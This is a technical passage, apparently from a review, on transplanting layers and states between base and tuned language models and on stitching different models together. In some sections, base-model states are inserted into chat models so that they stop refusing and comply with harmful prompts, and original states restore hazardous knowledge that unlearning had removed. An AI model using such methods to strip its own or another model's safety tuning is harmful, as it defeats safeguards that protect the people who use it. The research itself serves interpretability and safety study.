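Swapping the layers preserved general ability. With automatically chosen layers, Llama scored 50.2 percent on MGSM and 56.2 percent on reading comprehension, compared with 48.8 and 56.3 for the target-language models. Qwen3 scored 55.4 and 70.5, compared with 53.8 and 70.1. But language tuning had improved these scores only slightly or even lowered them, so they are weak evidence of which layers carry the new language skill.

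The selection rule also assumes that layers whose weights change more are more important. In Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, the size of the weight change poorly predicted where refusal disappeared. In Llama, the safety-tuned model had changed more in the middle layers and the Korean model more at both ends, but Shin and Hwang found this pattern less clear in Bengali and Swahili.

### Where reasoning training takes effect

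Transplants from reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length, suggest that the middle layers carry this ability, though the exact depth varies. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared base and reasoning-trained versions of six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they looked for the span of neighboring layers where training had most changed how similar the activations were to those elsewhere in the network. These spans covered 15 to 35 percent of the layers and did not coincide with the largest weight changes.

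They copied each span from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned version of the same model. On average, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on 87 math problems (95 percent interval 0.8 to 5.6). It rose by 4.2 points (1.8 to 6.6) on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and by 5.1 points (1.2 to 9.1) on the 2025 AIME. Copying equally wide spans that did not overlap the selected one lowered average accuracy.

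Part of this difference arises because the selected spans did less damage. They preserved 91.9 percent of the answers that had been right before the transplant, compared with 82.2 percent for spans elsewhere. With the selected spans, the recipient also solved 18.1 percent of the problems it had previously failed, compared with 10.0 percent for spans elsewhere.

The recipients were instruction-tuned except in one experiment, in which Lee and colleagues copied layers 8–14 of OLMo 3 7B from several stages of reasoning training into the pretrained base model. The gain on the 87 problems was 0.4 points with the earliest donor, 14.6 with one from step 20,000, and 6.9 and 8.0 with the last two. Seven tuned layers were enough to improve the base model substantially. Training the donor for longer did not always increase the gain, even though the donor itself kept improving on AIME.

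Reinforcement learning on images and text also seems to act above the lowest layers. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) divided vision-language models into lower, middle and upper thirds. Transplanting regions refined by reinforcement learning into the original supervised model improved its reasoning and its use of visual information in reasoning. In a separate test, freezing the middle or upper third during reinforcement learning removed most of the benefit of training, while freezing the lower third had much less effect. As the language experiments showed, though, freezing a layer tests what training needs, which may differ from what the trained model needs.

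### Can one kind of matrix carry reasoning?

Shao and Wu (2025) proposed in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* that one type of weight matrix, rather than layers at a particular depth, is mainly responsible for reasoning. This matrix is the output projection at the end of each attention module, which combines the results of the attention heads and writes them to the residual stream. In several reasoning models, it had changed more than any other type of matrix.

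Shao and Wu took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses and copied one type of matrix at a time, in every layer, into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. They tested the hybrids on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

| Copied matrices | Problems solved | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 2 | 2,421 |
| attention output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
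| query, key and value matrices | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| all (reasoning model) | 7 | 11,892 |

Transplanting the output projections nearly closed the gap, but the gain was only four problems and could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the equally small gain from copied matrices in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the same transplant made answers longer without notable improvement.

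The failures of the other hybrids are also weak evidence. With the reasoning model's MLPs, the base model produced repetitive nonsense, so the transplant had broken it. The value matrices determine what an attention head reads, and the output projection determines how it writes the result. Copying only one of them can stop them from working together, regardless of what each has learned.

For larger models, Shao and Wu therefore trained selected matrices instead of copying them. Training the output projections of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, together with its normalization, embedding and output head, raised its AIME score from 16.7 to 36.7 percent. Training all the weights gave the same AIME score but a higher score on a test of graduate-level science questions (59.1 compared with 52.0 percent). The experiment shows that training these matrices can produce much of the gain from full training. It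 doesn't show that other matrices would work less well, because Shao and Wu did not train a similar number of MLP or value weights without the output projections.

A small transplant might also improve math scores because the base model may already be able to do most of the reasoning once a few decisions are changed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3 4B before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answers but used the trained model's token wherever their top choices differed. This affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in accuracy.

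*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) traces much of the gain in OLMo 3 7B to the opening of the answer. The base model solved 41.7 percent of problems by itself and 77.7 percent when it continued an opening written by the model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 75.1 percent by itself, but 43.7 percent when it continued an opening written by the base model.

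In the same work, the later-layer updates to the attention output projections and the corresponding MLP matrices included directions related to the answer's opening, which favored tokens such as "Okay" and line breaks. Copying the output projections could therefore raise a math score by changing how the model begins its answer, without adding mathematical skill. The longer answers in Shao and Wu's experiment fit this explanation but do not prove it. A different opening is unlikely to give the base model an ability it lacks, such as the parsing skills that did not transfer through the KV cache.

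## When do layers from two models fit together?

The French reasoning model kept working after it received ten layers from the English one, although nobody had trained the two models' layers to work together. This is possible only if both models represent information in much the same way at the point where their layers meet. If they don't, a hybrid can lose a behavior because its upper layers can't use the state they receive, and the loss is then weak evidence about which layers carry the behavior.

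### The coordinates of the residual stream

A feature such as "this request is harmful" corresponds roughly to a direction in the residual stream, and its strength corresponds to how far the state extends in that direction. The next layer's weights respond to particular directions at particular scales, but which direction represents which feature is largely arbitrary. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would give a network with the same outputs, apart from details of the normalization. Two networks that started from different random weights can therefore compute the same function in different coordinates.

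A made-up example with two numbers per state shows the problem. Model A's upper layer uses the first number as the logit for "yes" and the second as the logit for "no". For one question, A's lower layers produce the state (3, 1), so A answers "yes". Model B does the same computation in coordinates turned by 90 degrees. Its lower layers produce (−1, 3), and its upper layer uses the second number as the logit for "yes" and the negative of the first as the logit for "no", so B also gets 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no".

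If A's upper layer receives B's state directly, "yes" gets a logit of −1 and "no" a logit of 3, and the hybrid gives the wrong answer. Both parts work correctly in their own models. A linear map that turns the state back repairs the hybrid:

```
|  0  1 |   | -1 |   | 3 |
| -1  0 | × |  3 | = | 1 |
```

A difference in scale can cause a similar error. Suppose an upper layer outputs "yes" only when the first number exceeds the second by more than 1.5. It outputs "yes" for (3, 1) but not for (1.5, 0.5), even though both vectors point in the same direction. Real layers normalize the state before they use it, so a change in its overall size matters less than a change in the size of one feature relative to the others.

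A tuned model starts with the same coordinates as its base model. Rotating them would require coordinated changes to many matrices and wouldn't improve the model, because the rotated network would give the same outputs. Tuning can still move, strengthen or remove individual features, and a transplant is supposed to detect those changes.

### Evidence from tuned models and their base models

Zhou tested whether a rotation could explain why tuned upper layers have less effect on the base model's state. For each of the five model pairs, Zhou used half of the prompts to find the rotation that brings the two models' states closest together. If the rows of X and Y are the centered states of the two models, this means finding the matrix Q that minimizes

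‖XQ − Y‖, with QᵀQ = I

The condition allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. If tuning had rotated the coordinates, this correction should have helped the tuned upper layers use the base state and reduced the upstream-dependence interaction. On the other half of the prompts, the interaction was 1.609 logits without the correction and 1.615 with it. The tuned upper layers must therefore lose much of their effect for another reason, most likely because the base state lacks something that the tuned lower layers add. Because the test corrects only for a single rotation of all states, it would not detect a change of scale or a shift in only a few features.

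Laubrock compared the states with linear CKA, the similarity score introduced earlier. At the tokens of the textbook summaries, the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus scored between 0.97 and 0.999 across layers. At the position where the answer begins, their scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Gemma 3's scores at the summary tokens ranged more widely, from 0.42 to 0.99, and were lowest at middle depths. Its median at the answer position was only 0.20 to 0.31.

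High CKA scores are weaker evidence than they look. Laubrock warns that the score is biased upward when there are few texts and many dimensions, here 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. For centered states X and Y, the score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For two unrelated sets of random numbers with n texts and d dimensions, this bias is about d / (d + n), or 0.94 here. Real states vary along far fewer independent directions, so the actual bias must be smaller, as the low scores at the answer position confirm. The difference between the scores at the text and answer positions is therefore more informative than the scores near 1.

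CKA also can't detect the mismatch in the two-number example. Multiplying Y by a rotation leaves all three terms in the formula unchanged, so models A and B would score exactly 1 even though their layers don't fit together. A high score means that two models arrange the same texts in a similar pattern, but connecting their layers directly also requires the patterns to have the same orientation.

Running the hybrids tests this requirement directly. On 40 ordinary texts, Laubrock's hybrids of Apertus had a perplexity of 6.0 to 6.7, and those of OLMo 2 had 8.2 to 9.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and it would have been far higher if the upper layers couldn't use their input. Good text prediction doesn't guarantee an exact fit, though, since several of these hybrids gave authorship judgments outside the range of their parents. The perplexities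 also cover only Apertus and OLMo 2, which both had high CKA scores. For Gemma 3, Laubrock relies on the probes, which worked almost equally well on either model's text states. Gemma 3 4B kept most of its benchmark accuracy with base MLPs in its upper layers, so Gemma's layers evidently don't need very similar states to work together.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to test whether two models share coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Like a layer, it responds to fixed directions at fixed scales, so one trained on the base model should fail on the tuned model if tuning has rotated or rescaled the states. Researchers replaced the middle-layer states of chat models with an autoencoder's reconstruction. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model predicted text about equally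 well whether the autoencoder was trained on the base model's states or the chat model's.

However, the autoencoders failed on a small share of tokens with unusually large states, such as the start-of-text marker. They did not transfer in the first-generation Gemma 2B either, whose weights had changed unusually strongly during tuning. A later test on other fine-tuned models also found a marked loss in Gemma 2B, but an acceptable one in Mistral 7B. The shared dictionary of Minder and colleagues is a less strict test of whether two models share coordinates, because it represents a concept by one direction in each model, and the two directions can differ.

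### Telling a changed behavior from a broken hybrid

Even if two models share coordinates, their states can differ so much that the upper layers stop working properly. Sharma and Trivedi checked this for refusal by giving the upper layers other altered states at the same depth. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat as percentages of 100 harmful prompts.

| State after layer 10 | Refused | Complied | Degenerate |
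|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's own state | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Base state for the same prompt | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| Own state plus noise as large as the difference from the base state | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Own state plus that difference, randomly rotated | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Base state for an unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Chat model's state for an unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Chat model's average state | 0 | 0 | 100 |

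Only the base state for the same prompt made the model comply with a substantial share of the requests. Noise as large as the difference between the two models' states had no effect, even though that difference is about as large as the states themselves in this part of the network. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the loss of refusal.

The noise is equal in size to the real difference, but it is a less strict control than that suggests. A random change spreads over all 4,096 dimensions, so its typical component along any one direction is only 1/64 of its length. The real difference may be concentrated in directions that the upper layers use, and a damaging change in those directions could also stop refusals. The rise in compliance from 3 to 34 percent is stronger evidence, because a model that was only damaged would be unlikely to carry out the requests.

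The control with states from unrelated text shows what serious damage looks like. These states produced gibberish just as often when they came from the chat model itself, so the gibberish doesn't mean that the two models are incompatible. It probably occurred because the upper layers had to continue one text with the states of another. The base model's states for the right prompt were far more usable than the chat model's own states for the wrong one.

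The upper layers also need a separate base state for each token. When Sharma and Trivedi added the average difference between the two models to every state, Llama 2 still refused 94 percent of the requests. But the layers don't have to match exactly. Inserting the base state from layer 8 at layer 10 lowered refusals to 43 percent, and inserting the one from layer 12 lowered them to 21 percent. With the base state from layer 14, 79 percent of the responses were degenerate.

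In another test, Sharma and Trivedi gradually mixed the two states:

h = h_tuned + λ(h_base − h_tuned)

Refusal did not change up to λ = 0.5 and fell steadily between 0.75 and 1. At λ = 0.5, the upper layers received a state that neither model would normally produce, yet they still generated ordinary refusals. This suggests that the upper layers work well with states between the two models, and that half of the tuned contribution is enough to maintain refusal.

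The results were clearer in other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, base states at layer 24 raised compliance from 4 to 41 percent, while compliance with noise was 6 percent. With base states, only 3 percent of responses were degenerate, the same as in the intact model. In the Qwen2.5 7B model trained on bad medical advice, clean states at layer 10 lowered harmful answers to unrelated questions from 35 to 4 percent, while noise and rotated differences left them at 23 to 39 percent.

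The Llama 2 results are harder to interpret because so many of the responses were degenerate, especially with deeper cuts. This doesn't necessarily mean that the layers fit badly, because the category includes responses that only repeat the prompt or its chat tags, which a base model may also write when given an unfamiliar chat template. With 30 of 32 layers from the base model, the hybrid's next-token probabilities were very close to the base model's (a KL divergence of 0.16 nats) and far from the chat model's (2.12 nats). A fair test would compare the hybrid's share of degenerate responses with the intact base model's share on the same prompts, since only the excess could be due to a poor fit.

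If two models fit together well, a transplant should also preserve skills that tuning did not change. Sharma and Trivedi tested three versions of the chat model Zephyr 7B that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. In the version trained with SimNPO, which changed weights throughout the network, accuracy on questions about this knowledge had fallen from 65.0 to 46.0 percent. Inserting the original model's states at layer 14 brought it back to 65.4 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed at any insertion depth, so the upper layers could use the original states for both kinds of questions.

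The two other unlearning methods changed only three or four layers near the bottom. Most of the upper layers were therefore identical in both models, so we would expect them to fit well. None of these hybrids shows that the unlearned model still had the knowledge, because the original model's states may have supplied it.

### What could weaken the fit

The two models in each pair start from the same weights, but tuning can still make them diverge. Few experiments have varied one possible cause of poor fit while keeping everything else the same.

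| Possible cause | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | partly | French and English models worked together after about 10 billion tokens of training each, but the last OLMo 3 reasoning checkpoints improved the base model less than an earlier one |
| Higher learning rate | for one habit | a tuned cache made the base model answer in German at all LoRA rates, but only 21 percent of the time at the highest rate for full fine-tuning |
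| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | yes | Llama models trained to refuse mostly wrote degenerate text at the cuts where refusal disappeared, but the SimNPO hybrids kept their general knowledge |
| New chat template | not separately | most tests use either plain text or the tuned model's template |
| New vocabulary | no | the experiments require a shared tokenizer |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | hardly | one such model had its MLPs exchanged |

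Transfer can weaken even when the layers still fit together. Stronger training can move more of a behavior into the weights of the upper layers, so that copying the lower layers or their states transfers less of it. The later OLMo 3 checkpoints may also have distributed computation differently across layers. To distinguish these changes from a poorer fit, researchers could also test the hybrid on a task that both models perform equally well. If its score on that task also falls as training gets longer or stronger, the layers are probably becoming less compatible.

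Whether layers fit together may depend on how far the weights have moved by the end of tuning, which is determined by the learning rate, the number of steps and the data. The learning rate alone may not decide the fit, since the French and English layers worked together without buffer layers despite a high rate.

A new chat template can also cause problems, because its markers may be tokens that were rare in the base model's pretraining data. The base layers can then produce unusual states at the positions where the tuned upper layers read information about the conversation. Developers sometimes add new tokens for which the base model has no trained embedding, so a hybrid that uses the base model's embedding would start from a roughly random vector at those positions. Running the same hybrid with and without the template would show how much of a failure comes from these tokens.

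Mixture-of-experts models could be more sensitive to small differences, because a router selects the MLPs with the highest scores for each token. Suppose the router must select one of two MLPs, which score 0.51 and 0.49. A slight change in the incoming state can reverse their order and send the token through a different MLP. In an ordinary layer, an equally small change normally has only a small effect on the output. Zhou's five pairs contain no mixture-of-experts models, and Zhou does not extend the results to them.

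### Models without a shared origin

If two models started from different random weights, researchers have to train a map between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected smaller and larger models from the same family. These models had trained on the same data, but their states had different lengths, so even a direct connection was impossible. For each pair, they trained one map in each direction:

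h_B ≈ h_A P + b

The matrix P converts one model's directions into the other's, and the vector b shifts all states by the same amount. Chen and colleagues trained the maps to reproduce the other model's states and to reverse each other, not to predict text. The table shows the loss on ordinary web text in nats per token, where lower is better.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Loss of the hybrid | Loss of the two original models |
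|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 3.07 and 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 2.77 and 3.07 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.99 | 3.60 and 3.14 |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 4.21 | 3.14 and 3.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 3.28 | 2.52 and 2.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.73 | 2.36 and 2.52 |

All six hybrids worked, but none predicted text better than either of its original models. The hybrid with GPT-2 small under GPT-2 medium predicted text almost as well as GPT-2 small alone. The larger Gemma model did much worse on states from the smaller one. Its loss rose by 0.92 nats, making its perplexity about two and a half times as high.

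The Gemma result also shows that a state can contain information that the receiving layers can't use. When Chen and colleagues mapped the 2B model's states into the 9B model's coordinates and back, the 2B model's loss rose by less than 1 percent, so the conversions preserved nearly everything the 2B model needed. But the upper layers of the 9B model made much poorer use of the converted state. The maps were trained only on web text, so it is unclear how well they would handle chat templates.

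Features also differed in how well they transferred. Chen and colleagues sorted the features of GPT-2 small into structural ones, such as the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as food. Structural features generally transferred well. Semantic features either transferred well or hardly at all, perhaps because the larger model uses its additional dimensions for more specific meanings. Some features can therefore disappear completely without this being apparent from a hybrid's average loss.

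Joining two different architectures is harder still. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) connected the transformer Tulu-Pythia 6.9B with RWKV-4-Raven 7B, a recurrent model that carries a summary of the earlier text forward instead of attending to every earlier token. The conditions were favorable, since both models have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, use the same tokenizer, and were trained on the same large collection of text. Even so, states from corresponding layers had an average CKA of only 0.05, hardly more than the 0.03 for layers at different depths.

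Kotama and colleagues trained a small network, the adapter, to convert states between the models through a shared intermediate representation. They trained it on about 232,000 token positions from a set of instructions called Alpaca and left both language models unchanged. The table shows accuracy on two sets of science questions, where guessing gives about 25 percent, and perplexity on two kinds of text.

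| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ | Perplexity on Alpaca | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 65.3% | 81.0% | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| RWKV | 61.8% | 67.0% | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| 5 Pythia layers, then 27 RWKV layers | 62.2% | 69.2% | 3.9 | 45.0 |
| 5 RWKV layers, then 27 Pythia layers | 59.6% | 70.9% | 6.4 | 93.9 |

Kotama and colleagues built eight hybrids that answered the questions about as well as RWKV, but none matched Pythia. With 25 RWKV layers below 7 Pythia layers, accuracy fell to 47.0 and 51.1 percent. The adapter caused part of the loss. When Pythia's own states passed through it after the fifth layer and returned to Pythia, accuracy on SciQ fell from 81.0 to 74.8 percent.

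The high perplexity on Wikipedia text suggests that the adapter had learned to match the models' states mainly on the kind of text it was trained on. Fitting a linear map with a shift to Wikipedia text lowered the perplexity of the hybrid with Pythia at the bottom from 45.0 to 21.7, still far above RWKV's 11.3. Base and tuned models need no such conversion, because tuning leaves most of their coordinates in place for any kind of text.

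### What a trained map can add

A trained map makes a successful hybrid harder to interpret because the map may supply what the lower layers lack. Suppose researchers put base lower layers under tuned upper layers and train a map to reproduce the tuned model's states. The map would learn every change it can predict from the base state, including much of what the lower layers learned during tuning. The hybrid might then behave like the tuned model, making the tuned lower layers look unnecessary even though the map had replaced them.

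Even a very simple map could have this effect. With the chat template, adding Gupta and colleagues' single fixed vector brought the Llama base model to about half of the tuned model's accuracy. The shift b in Chen and colleagues' map is also a fixed vector, so it could carry part of a chat skill without translating anything. In the example with two numbers, a map that ignored its input and always produced (3, 1) would be right on every question whose answer is "yes".

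A more flexible map between models can do more computation of its own, beyond translating states. With 5 RWKV layers below 27 Pythia layers, a linear map with a shift scored 47.5 percent on SciQ, compared with 70.9 percent for the more flexible adapter. The adapter may have translated the RWKV states more accurately, or it may have done some additional computation. Kotama and colleagues caution that the two maps also differed in their training data and objective. With Pythia layers below RWKV layers, the two maps had similar accuracy.

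The map's training objective also matters. A map trained on the final task can produce any state that leads the upper layers to the right answer, including states the receiving model would never produce by itself. This helps explain how Smith and colleagues could stitch clustered random noise into an image classifier. Training the map to match states, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but a close match does not guarantee that the receiving model can use the converted states. Kotama and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and Xin in which a linear map between small Pythia models explained 88 percent of the variance in the target states. Replacing the receiving model's own states with the converted ones still lowered its performance on multi-step reasoning tasks.

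A successful direct transplant between a base and a tuned model is easier to interpret than one that uses a fitted map, but a failure may come from mismatched coordinates. A fitted rotation can help identify such a mismatch. It is less likely than a general map to add a skill, because it preserves the distances between states and has far less freedom. If the rotation restores the behavior, the coordinates were probably the problem.
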